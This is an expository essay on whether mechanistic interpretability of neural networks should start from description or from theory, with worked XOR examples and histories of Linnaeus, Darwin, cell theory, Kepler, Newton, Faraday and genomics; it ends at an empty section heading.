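# Description or theory first in the study of neural network internals

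## Two ways to study the inside of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are neural networks with billions of weights. Their developers can measure what such a model does far more easily than they can explain how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Much of the interest in this work comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Two networks can give the same answers on every test through different internal computations, and then disagree on an input that no test included.

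Researchers who study these internal routes disagree about where to start. Some describe particular mechanisms in particular networks and expect general laws, if there are any, to emerge from comparing them. Others start from general principles, usually mathematical, and try to derive what researchers should find inside a network. Judging between the two approaches requires some idea of what the parts of a network are and what experiments on those parts can show.

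### A network small enough to read

The basic part is the neuron, or unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe it as a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The neuron then outputs $f(z)$, which is called its activation. A very common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

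The textbook's example is a network for "exclusive or" (XOR), a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron are enough:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ | $y$ with $h_2$ forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
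| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on. The neuron $h_2$ becomes active only when both are on, and the output neuron then subtracts $h_2$ twice, which cancels the count.

Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulate these weights. Real networks get theirs by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this a great many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

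$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\nabla$ for its slope with respect to each weight and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Nothing in the rule mentions counting, or a neuron for "both inputs on". If a trained network contains such a neuron, somebody has to find it.

"Both inputs are on" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for the property and for what carries it inside the network, although what a model represents and where it does so are different questions. In the XOR network, the carrier is one neuron. In larger networks, it is usually a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of proportions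 across many neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that a circuit should be the smallest part of the network responsible for the task.

Many neurons in large networks look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. This hypothesis led researchers to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to rewrite the original network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set.

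Researchers again disagree about how much individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In a language model, the most studied type of neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" when the text is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A list of the inputs alone would show two unrelated topics, although the neuron's contribution is the same. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that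 neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Researchers can therefore test the choice of what to count as a part.

### Changing a part to see what it does

Researchers can study activations by observing them or by intervening to change them. Observation alone can mislead, because a researcher may be able to read a property off the activations even though the network doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point with examples from brains as well as language models. Most claims about mechanisms therefore rest on interventions.

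The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers set part of the network to zero and observe the output. The last column of the table shows the outputs when $h_2$ is set to zero, and only the answer for 1, 1 becomes wrong. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, replacing $h_2$'s value during a run on 0, 1 with its value from a run on 1, 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Steering adds a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a particular way.

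If intervening on a part of a network changes the output, the part matters, but the change doesn't yet show what the part does. Hu and colleagues treat the step from causal relevance to causal role as a separate inference. Interventions can mislead even in a network as small as the XOR network. Forcing $h_1$ to zero makes the output 0 for every input, which is correct for 0, 0 and for 1, 1. A researcher who tested only those two inputs would wrongly conclude that $h_1$ does nothing.

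Larger systems also compensate for damage. When researchers ablate attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, later parts make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Similarly, in zebra finches, silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation they think a part performs, then derive where an intervention should have an effect and where it should have none. The claim "$h_2$ cancels the count when both inputs are on" meets this standard because it predicts damage in only one row of the table.

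### Describing first or deriving first

In the natural-history, or descriptive, approach, researchers describe and compare particular mechanisms before seeking general laws. They start by picking a behaviour or a part of a network and examining it. Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, described its interpretability team's routine as two steps, identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact. A result is an account of one mechanism in one network that holds up when researchers intervene on the network. The best-known statement of the approach came in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues proposed treating interpretability as a natural science like biology, as Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits* reported.

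The theory-first approach starts from general principles or formal definitions and derives what networks should contain. For example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron can compute XOR. A neuron that switches on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold divides the possible inputs by a straight line, and no straight line separates the inputs for which XOR is 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), from those for which it is 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1). We can therefore conclude, without examining any particular network, that a network of such neurons needs at least one neuron between its inputs and its output neuron to compute XOR.

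The proof applies to every network of this kind but doesn't show what the hidden neurons do. The table shows what $h_2$ does in one network, but it gives no reason to expect a neuron that does the same in another.

Modern theorists want more than impossibility proofs. Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks, modelled on mechanics in physics. For them, a result is a quantitative prediction derived from a first-principles description of training and confirmed by measurement. They mostly want to predict coarse statistics, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, and they deliberately give up detail. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics, and expect the two approaches to help each other.

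Work that starts from a hypothesis is theory-first only if the hypothesis follows from something general, like the training rule. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) draws a different distinction, between top-down methods, which begin by listing algorithms a model might be running, and bottom-up methods, which begin from data. A top-down method can start from a guess about the algorithm inside one network, but that is a hypothesis about a single specimen, and naturalists made many such hypotheses.

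Descriptive work can also rest on theory without appearing to. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits with hypothesising a list of features and building increasingly elaborate tools to extract them. Cammarata thinks the field turned to these tools because it misread early evidence for superposition. Whether or not that is right, a catalogue of SAE features looks purely descriptive but depends on a theoretical assumption. If the assumption is wrong, some of the catalogue's entries reflect the tool rather than the network.

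Researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for, a separate question that is often confused with this one. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand networks fully. Pragmatic interpretability aims for measurable progress on chosen safety tasks, often through proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for a safety goal on future ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the team's move from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability.

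Researchers can pursue either an ambitious or a pragmatic aim, and can start from either description or theory. A complete account of every neuron in an image model would be ambitious and descriptive, and a full learning mechanics would be ambitious and theoretical. Neel Nanda, whose team made the pragmatic turn, described a pragmatic and descriptive aim when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he wants interpretability to "do model biology" on worrying behaviour and report whether it is cause for concern. Pragmatic theory is harder to find, but it is coherent. A formula that predicted from the weights how often a model will produce some rare harmful output would be theoretical in origin, and researchers could score it on models that exist today. An argument that full understanding is out of reach therefore doesn't favour either description or theory.

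### Every weight readable, the behaviour unexplained

Researchers who study neural networks already have the equations of the system they are studying, whereas biologists had to start with observation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. Natural sciences examine physical things by experiment, and formal sciences such as algebra prove theorems about abstract ones. On their account, interpretability is a natural science whose objects are artificial, because people make them, and formal, because a network is a mathematical function. Its researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can alter any activation to any precision, but they still cannot say why a network handles new inputs as it does. They therefore use observation to understand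 a mathematical object, which reverses the way physicists use mathematics to describe what they observe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers should approach networks as naturalists approach a complex system. Simon and colleagues start from the same facts and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that the obstacle is "complexity" rather than "opacity". They consider the field an unusually good place to build a theory because it already has its equations of motion and researchers can measure every quantity in them. The openness of networks makes both approaches easier, so it is not a reason to prefer either. A naturalist can dissect the same network repeatedly without damaging it, and a theorist can train a thousand new ones to check one prediction.

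Complete access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate every circuit. In one approach, they looked for sub-networks that reproduce the behaviour and then interpreted their neurons as logic gates. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the other approach, they started with a candidate algorithm and searched the network for places where it might be running. With only two candidates, they found 159 placements that passed the standard causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

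When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations on the circuit route rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Large models also use their neurons for many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous than these small networks, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

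Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one ideal explanation, whose steps match the network's own activations layer by layer. They consider matching outputs too weak a test. But in the XOR experiment, hundreds of interpretations per circuit fit the activations as well as the outputs, though only after the experimenters had sorted the activations into 0s and 1s. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Their standard seems more useful for alignment. Having two explanations is harmless if they give the same predictions about everything a model will do, including under intervention, but dangerous if their predictions match on the tests and differ once the model is deployed.

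### What to ask of each case

A catalogue of neurons and an equation for training are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each. What did the researchers find? How long did it take? Did the finding hold for other models? Did it help with an alignment problem?

A finding about the inside of a neural network may be a mechanism, a law or only a better tool for studying networks, and researchers sometimes present a better tool as a mechanism or a law. The time it takes to describe a model matters because developers replace their models within months, so a description that takes years may be finished after the model has gone out of use.

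The question about other models is a test of universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and the answer can be mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant neuron activations in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then allowed 23 open models the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each needed per token (a word or piece of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so the larger models were sparser but harder to read by that measure. Whether a finding carries over also depends on what is being compared. Hu and colleagues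 cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

Help with alignment has to be measured against what researchers could have done anyway. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using neurons they had picked out by function. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

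## How other sciences moved from collecting to theory

Researchers who want to describe networks first often appeal to the history of biology, and those who want theory first tend to appeal to physics. Chris Olah, for example, has compared the study of circuits with early microscopists' study of cells. These comparisons are worth checking because both histories are more complicated than short accounts suggest.

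### Linnaeus's classes and Darwin's reason for them

In 1735 the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus published a classification of the natural world that sorted plants mainly by the number and arrangement of their stamens, the male parts of the flower. The method was quick, and it helped botanists in different countries agree on which plant they were holding. It also separated plants that plainly belong together. Rice has six stamens and wheat has three, so Linnaeus put these two grasses in different classes. He knew the system was artificial and hoped botanists would find a natural one.

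Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared 124 years later. Darwin explained that species fall into groups within groups because the members of each group descend from a common ancestor. This also explained why counting stamens was a flawed way to classify plants, since the number can change while the ancestry stays the same. But nobody could have deduced from natural selection that there would be grasses. Darwin needed the collections, and he went to them with questions. In a December 1860 letter to the economist Henry Fawcett, he recalled tabulating plants from areas of different sizes and puzzling over why they were so diverse.

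Fawcett defended Darwin's method at a scientific meeting in Manchester in September 1861, where the naturalist Edwin Lankester seems to have wished Darwin had published only his facts. Darwin's reply to Fawcett, dated 18 September, is a famous attack on pure description. He recalled that people had once wanted geologists only to observe and not to theorise. Someone had remarked that, at that rate, a man might as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours. Darwin thought it odd that anyone could not see that useful observation "must be for or against some view".

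The gravel-pit joke in Darwin's letter is a weak argument, because no serious naturalist collected facts indiscriminately. Linnaeus, for example, had a view about which parts of a plant mattered. Darwin gave better evidence later in the letter, where he mentioned a pamphlet from Moscow. Its author, Hermann Trautschold, had known for several years that the local Jurassic rocks held fossils intermediate between species, but he saw no value in them until he read the *Origin* in German and realized that specimens he already owned could serve as evidence.

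Darwin still read the pamphlet critically. Beside one list of intermediate forms, he noted in pencil that they all seemed to come from the same bed of rock, which would make them poor evidence of change over time. He expected the real test to come from Thomas Davidson, a specialist in description who knew certain fossil shellfish better than anyone in Europe and was considering a study of their descent. Darwin thought such work would settle the fate of his book "one way or the other".

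### Cells, and how Schwann got their origin wrong

In 1665 Robert Hooke looked at a slice of cork through a microscope and saw that it consisted of tiny compartments, which he called cells. *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* (Somssich, 2022) recounts that Hooke immediately used these mostly empty compartments to explain why cork is light, floats and springs back when squeezed. The theory that all organisms consist of cells came 174 years later.

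Microscopists learned a good deal in between without any such theory. In 1682 Nehemiah Grew showed that plants have internal organs, which many people had doubted. Early in the nineteenth century, Charles-François Brisseau de Mirbel proposed that a plant is one continuous membrane enclosing all its cells. His colleagues attacked the idea, and some thirty years later he tested it on a single species, the liverwort *Marchantia polymorpha*, which he chose because the whole plant consists of the tissue in question. From this one species he concluded that his general view was wrong.

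Matthias Schleiden wanted to know where new cells come from, but his choice of specimen misled him. He watched the endosperm of palm seeds, the tissue that feeds the embryo, where nuclei multiply first and cell walls form around them later, which is unusual. He saw nuclei floating free and concluded that every new cell forms from scratch around a nucleolus, a granule inside the nucleus. In 1837 he described the importance of the nucleus to Theodor Schwann over dinner. Schwann had seen nuclei in the cells of toads, and he soon found them in mammalian cartilage too. In 1839 Schwann published a general theory with three claims: all organisms consist of cells, the cell is their basic unit, and new cells form out of shapeless fluid around a nucleus. The third claim is false, because new cells come from the division of other cells.

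Schwann was wrong about how cells form, even though he was unusually careful about method. In *Microscopical Researches*, he promised to separate observation from theory so that readers could always tell them apart. Yet his list of the phenomena "observed" in the formation of cells begins with a nucleolus appearing, then a nucleus forming around it, then a cell forming around the nucleus, a process that doesn't happen. On this he built a theory that cells form somewhat as crystals do, out of a concentrated solution. He inferred that new cells should appear where the nutrient fluid is most concentrated, found that they did, and took this as a sign that his reasoning was sound.

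The botanist Barthélemy Dumortier had already observed plant cells dividing in 1832, according to Hektoen International (2022), and Hugo von Mohl documented division in an alga in 1835. Robert Remak confirmed it in animals in the 1840s, and Rudolf Virchow's endorsement in 1855 made it widely known. Somssich reports that the cell theory was so attractive as a whole that its false account of how cells form held back research on cell division for decades. The nineteenth-century article *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories* criticizes a New York textbook for still teaching that account in 1857 and attributes the error to Schleiden and Schwann's authority.

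Darwin had a general explanation for delays like this one. He remarked that false facts are very harmful because they often endure, whereas false views do little harm because people enjoy disproving them (quoted in Nurse, 2021, *Biology must generate ideas as well as data*). Schwann recorded his false view of how cells form as a fact. If an interpretability researcher mislabels a feature and catalogues the label as an observation, the error may endure in the same way.

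### Brahe's measurements and Newton's derivation

Theorists usually prefer the example from physics. From 1576, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about twenty years measuring the positions of the planets without a telescope, often to within one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). His assistant Johannes Kepler then tried to fit a circular orbit to Mars, but his best attempt was wrong by up to eight arcminutes. Earlier astronomers could not have noticed such a small error, but Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements and gave up on the circle.

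In 1609 Kepler published two laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In 1619 he added a third law, that the square of a planet's period, $T$, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, $r$. These laws describe regularities in the data, and Kepler had no satisfactory explanation for them.

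Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687, by deriving all three from general laws of motion and a single force. The case of a circular orbit shows how the third law leads to that force. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at a rate

$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2}$$

Kepler's law says that $T^2 = k r^3$, with the same constant $k$ for every planet. Substituting this for $T^2$ gives

$$a = \frac{4\pi^2}{k r^2}$$

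so the pull of the Sun must weaken with the square of the distance. Newton could then test the idea on something that Kepler's laws don't mention. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so it should fall towards the Earth with 1/3,600 of the stone's acceleration, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure. The derivation also corrected the laws it started from. Planets attract one another, so no orbit is exactly an ellipse.

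Newton took the law of gravity he had inferred from the planets and applied it to the Moon. Advocates of a theory of deep learning hope to repeat that kind of step, which had no equivalent in descriptive biology. But Newton needed Kepler's laws, which Kepler had derived from Brahe's tables. In 1596, without those tables, Kepler tried to explain the distances between the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids between their orbits. The scheme was elegant and gave a reason why there should be exactly six planets. It was wrong, and there are more than six, but Kepler never entirely abandoned it.

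Planetary motion was also an easy subject. The Sun holds more than 99% of the solar system's mass, so each planet moves almost as if the others were absent. Nothing inside a language model dominates in that way. Deep learning theorists partly accept this when they predict coarse statistics rather than details.

### Experiments without a theory to test

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made a more careful version of Darwin's complaint about facts gathered without a view. He argued that a mature field works within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards. Without one, all facts seem about equally relevant, and collecting them is close to random. In his account, the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, came from people who thought of electricity as a fluid and so tried to bottle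 it. Someone experimenting at random might never have built one.

Whether Kuhn's warning applies to interpretability depends on whether the field has a paradigm. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argues that it has always had one. He says researchers inherited from computational neuroscience the assumption that internal states represent things, and the habit of damaging parts of a system to see what happens, according to the blogger elsiejang1's summary in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. If Sharkey is right, random collecting is a smaller danger for people who describe networks than collecting guided by borrowed assumptions that nobody has tested on networks.

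The historian Friedrich Steinle argues that experiments can be systematic without testing a theory. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he describes "exploratory experimentation", which scientists typically use when they lack a theory or even suitable concepts. The experimenter varies one condition after another to discover which ones the effect depends on.

The best example is Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetic induction in 1831, which Ribe and Steinle (2002) retell in *Exploratory Experimentation*. Faraday had found that switching a current on or off in one coil produces a brief current in another. Before publishing, he spent several months varying the magnets, the wires, and the speed and direction of their motion. He tried to state a rule in terms of the magnets' poles, then compass directions and the tiny currents that André-Marie Ampère had supposed to exist inside magnets. Each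 rule failed to fit some result. Finally he tried the curves that iron filings form around a magnet, which people had long regarded as a curiosity, and found that one rule fit all his results. A current arises when the wire cuts the curves. James Clerk Maxwell built a mathematical theory of electromagnetism on Faraday's ideas about three decades later.

By varying his experiments for months, Faraday arrived at a concept that no existing theory contained. Newton's work on colour shows what a scientist can miss by starting from theory instead. Newton thought of colour as a sign of the mechanical properties of light rays, and he worked in a dark room with one sunbeam, where those properties were easiest to isolate. When a critic sent him many new experiments, he replied that one decisive experiment was enough. He dismissed his theory's problems with mixing colours as curiosities.

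In the 1950s the American inventor Edwin Land projected two black-and-white transparencies of the same scene on top of each other, one in red light and one in white. The standard theory, Newton's, predicted shades of pink, but viewers saw the scene in nearly full colour. Land ran 22 variations of the experiment and continued the work for more than twenty years. He concluded that the colour we see at a point depends on how much light the surface reflects compared with its surroundings, and not simply on the wavelengths that reach the eye. Newton's theory works for isolated spots of light in the dark, but much less well for ordinary seeing.

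Ribe and Steinle think the choice between exploratory and theory-driven experiments depends on how developed a field is, what kind of knowledge its researchers want and how many interacting parts the system has. A language model has billions of interacting parts and few agreed concepts, so by their criteria studying one is more like Faraday's problem than Newton's. Faraday was also looking for a law all along and constantly intervened in what he studied, so his example supports systematic experiments on networks much more than it supports long lists of features.

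### The quarrel over data after the genome

Strasser (2012), in *Collecting Nature*, argues that the usual history of biology leaves out much of what laboratory biologists do. In that history, naturalists named and classified until the laboratory displaced the museum around 1900, and molecular biology later finished making collecting a thing of the past. In the 1960s, researchers who traced evolution by comparing molecules mocked the anatomists by asking how many vertebrae a sponge has. But they needed sequences from many species to compare, so they too became collectors. Strasser (2011), in *The Experimenter's Museum*, describes GenBank, a database of DNA sequences founded in 1982, as belonging to both the experimental and the naturalist traditions, because experimenters produce the entries and biologists compare them as naturalists compared specimens.

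The sequencing of the human genome made the question urgent, because biologists could now collect data far faster than they could explain it. In *Sequences and consequences*, Sydney Brenner (2010), one of the founders of molecular biology, complained of "low input, high throughput, no output" research and called for a theory to turn data into knowledge. He looked back to the decade after 1953, when biologists combined thought with a few well-chosen experiments on viruses and bacteria to work out how genes are copied and how they act.

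Brenner also argued that working out how a system operates from measurements of its behaviour is an inverse problem, and that such problems usually have too many solutions. His example was finding a molecule's structure from the pattern X-rays make when they pass through its crystal. Detectors record the square of each wave's amplitude, so they lose its sign. With $n$ recorded spots there are $2^n$ possible combinations of signs, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 spots. James Watson and Francis Crick succeeded with DNA because they used other knowledge to guess a structure, then calculated what pattern it would produce. Brenner concluded that nobody can deduce a model of the cell from data, although data can rule one out.

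Brenner objected to the level of description as much as to description itself, and he proposed a better catalogue instead. A mammalian cell has about 20,000 active genes, but their products work in groups. If a group has ten members on average, there are about 2,000 groups, and the cell's compartments hold perhaps 200 each. Brenner wanted a map of these groups and the signals between them, from which biologists could calculate how a cell behaves.

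In *Hypotheses first*, the cancer researcher Robert Weinberg (2010) asked whether one huge sequencing project was worth the 20 or 30 small hypothesis-driven projects it displaced, and judged that sequencing tumours had so far brought modest returns. Todd Golub replied in the same issue of *Nature*, arguing, by Cottenie's account in *hypotheses or data first*, that collecting data had produced breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven work could not have. Kell and Oliver (2004) had already described such a finding. Systematic sequencing uncovered many unknown genes, a good number of them essential to life, while biologists who follow hypotheses tend to study the genes they already know.

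The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American project that had covered 33 cancers and over 11,000 samples by 2016, offers support for both starting with description and starting with theory. Its researchers found that some cancers from different tissues are more alike at the molecular level than cancers from the same tissue. But Plutynski shows in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project* how much theory went into the project from the start. Its planners assumed cancer was a disease of the genome and set out to separate the mutations that drive it from those that are merely present. They left the surrounding tissue out of the analysis, and its importance became clearer as the project went on. Some critics estimate that up to 40% of the findings in the original papers were false positives.

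A collection can also be useful even if no one derives a theory from it. Crystallographers had been depositing protein structures in a shared databank since 1971, and Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments measure them, although biologists still had no general account of how proteins fold.

Nurse, a geneticist who has led both the Royal Society and the Francis Crick Institute, returned to the dispute in 2021. He considers description necessary but insufficient, and complains of talks in which speakers present masses of data without saying what idea they are testing. He remarks that it would have been a pity if Darwin had stopped thinking after describing finches' beaks. Nurse wants journals and funders to tolerate reasonable ideas that prove wrong. His advice is sensible, but he doesn't say how a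 field should divide its time between description and theory, which is the hard question when time is short.

### Delays that are hard to compare

| Subject | Early description | General theory | Years between | A mistake on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Linnaeus, 1735 | Darwin, 1859 | 124 | Stamen counts separated related plants |
| Cells | Hooke, 1665 | Schwann, 1839 | 174 | An atypical tissue suggested a false origin for all cells |
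| Planets | Brahe, from 1576 | Newton, 1687 | 111 | Kepler derived the planets' distances from regular solids |
| Induction | Faraday, 1831 | Maxwell, 1865 | 34 | Faraday tried to state the rule in terms of poles and compass directions |

Description came before theory in each of these sciences, but collecting more descriptions did not by itself produce a theory. Darwin, Kepler and Faraday each had a question that the existing descriptions had not answered, and they answered it by using those records or making new ones. The natural-history approach would be useless to alignment researchers if they had to wait as long for a theory as Darwin or Schwann did.

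However, these intervals are less informative than they look. The interval for cells starts with Hooke only because we now know that the compartments he saw were cells. If it started with Schleiden's paper of 1838, it would be one year. Much of the period before 1838 was spent improving microscopes, which would have taken time whichever approach biologists preferred. Newton's interval includes the time it took to invent the mathematics he needed.

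The choice of episodes is a bigger problem. We remember Hooke's cork because a theory followed, and few people write about collections that led nowhere. Failed theories are forgotten in the same way. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson proposed that atoms are knotted vortices in an invisible fluid, and mathematicians and physicists developed the idea for about two decades before dropping it. To compare the approaches fairly, we would need to know how often each one fails, which we can't learn from a handful of famous successes.

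Simulations avoid this difficulty, because a modeller can rerun a simulated science many times with different rules for choosing experiments. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, discusses one such model, whose creators argued against using theory to choose which data to collect. Their reason, which the blogger finds plausible, is that scientists guided by a theory sample a narrower range of situations and can forget how unrepresentative their experiments are. The blogger also warns that such results depend on many assumptions about how scientists experiment, build theories and learn from each other. The model is a reason to vary experimental conditions widely, as Faraday did, but it is too artificial to determine how a laboratory should plan its work.

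### Treating networks as organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, because training gives their parts roles that no programmer planned. Most tools for explaining AI answer one narrow question, such as which words or pixels influenced a decision. Kästner and Crook want researchers to combine methods, as life scientists do, to divide a behaviour into sub-functions, find the parts that perform them, intervene on those parts and then try to rebuild the whole.

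Some researchers argue that understanding a network's internals helps people predict failures that ordinary tests miss. CLIP, an image model, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers who examined its neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

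One objection is that biologists don't understand brains either, after decades of work. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier, because researchers have complete access to them and can also build models designed for study. These differences are real, and they also weaken Brenner's argument, because measuring a network doesn't lose information the way X-ray measurements lose the signs of the waves. But they don't remove the problem entirely, since Méloux and colleagues could measure everything in their tiny XOR networks and still found many explanations that fitted.

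Copying and retraining would have shortened some of the historical delays more than others, because faster experiments don't help much if researchers already trust the wrong account. With these methods, Schleiden could have checked a claim based on one tissue against a thousand others in an afternoon. But the evidence against him was already available by 1835, three years before he published, and textbooks still taught his error for two more decades.

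Results last longer in biology than in AI research. Plant scientists still use the liverwort species that Mirbel studied as a model organism, while AI developers replace their models at least every year. Kästner and Crook consider the objection that researchers could never keep up, and answer that the effort may be worth it wherever AI is too dangerous to use without understanding. They add that if governments required some mechanistic explanation before high-stakes use, the delay would give democratic politics time to respond. But unless governments impose that requirement, developers will release models that nobody has explained.

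Kästner and Crook's more important answer is that findings may transfer from one model to the next. Biologists have good reason to expect this among species, because two plants that share a mechanism probably inherited it from a common ancestor. Work on one liverwort can therefore inform work on many plants. Successive language models often share a design and much of their training data, but they don't inherit circuits unless a developer builds one model from another's weights. Kästner and Crook rely instead on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's principle that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. The value of describing this year's models depends heavily on whether that principle is true, and it is the kind of general claim about networks that the theory-first approach is supposed to supply.

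## Descriptive methods tested where the answer is known

Schleiden's mistake about the origin of cells lasted so long partly because his contemporaries had no known answer to check it against. Researchers can find flaws in a method much sooner by testing it on something people already understand, such as a radio or a computer chip.

### A parts list for a broken radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, proposed such a test as a thought experiment. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, when biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. He thought they understood the process less as the facts accumulated.

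Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that the box should play music. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that a long metal rod is essential and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object. The laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two is needed. (An engineer would probably guess that they are aerials for different wavebands.)

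The finished catalogue would let the biologists replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but it wouldn't help if several parts were out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought biologists lacked a suitable language. They draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram, with arrows to everything else. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives each part's electrical values, so any engineer can calculate what the circuit should do. Researchers can also use such calculations to decide what to measure. When biochemists found that a reaction's measured rate differed from the calculated one, they knew to look for a missing enzyme.

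Neural networks already have a formal description in Lazebnik's sense, since the weights specify every connection exactly. But researchers lack a vocabulary of larger units, like the engineer's amplifiers and triggers, that would make an unfamiliar diagram readable. They can't learn how to get one from the radio story, because engineers can read a radio's diagram thanks to people having designed radios using a theory of electricity they already had, whereas nobody designed the circuits in a trained network.

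### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

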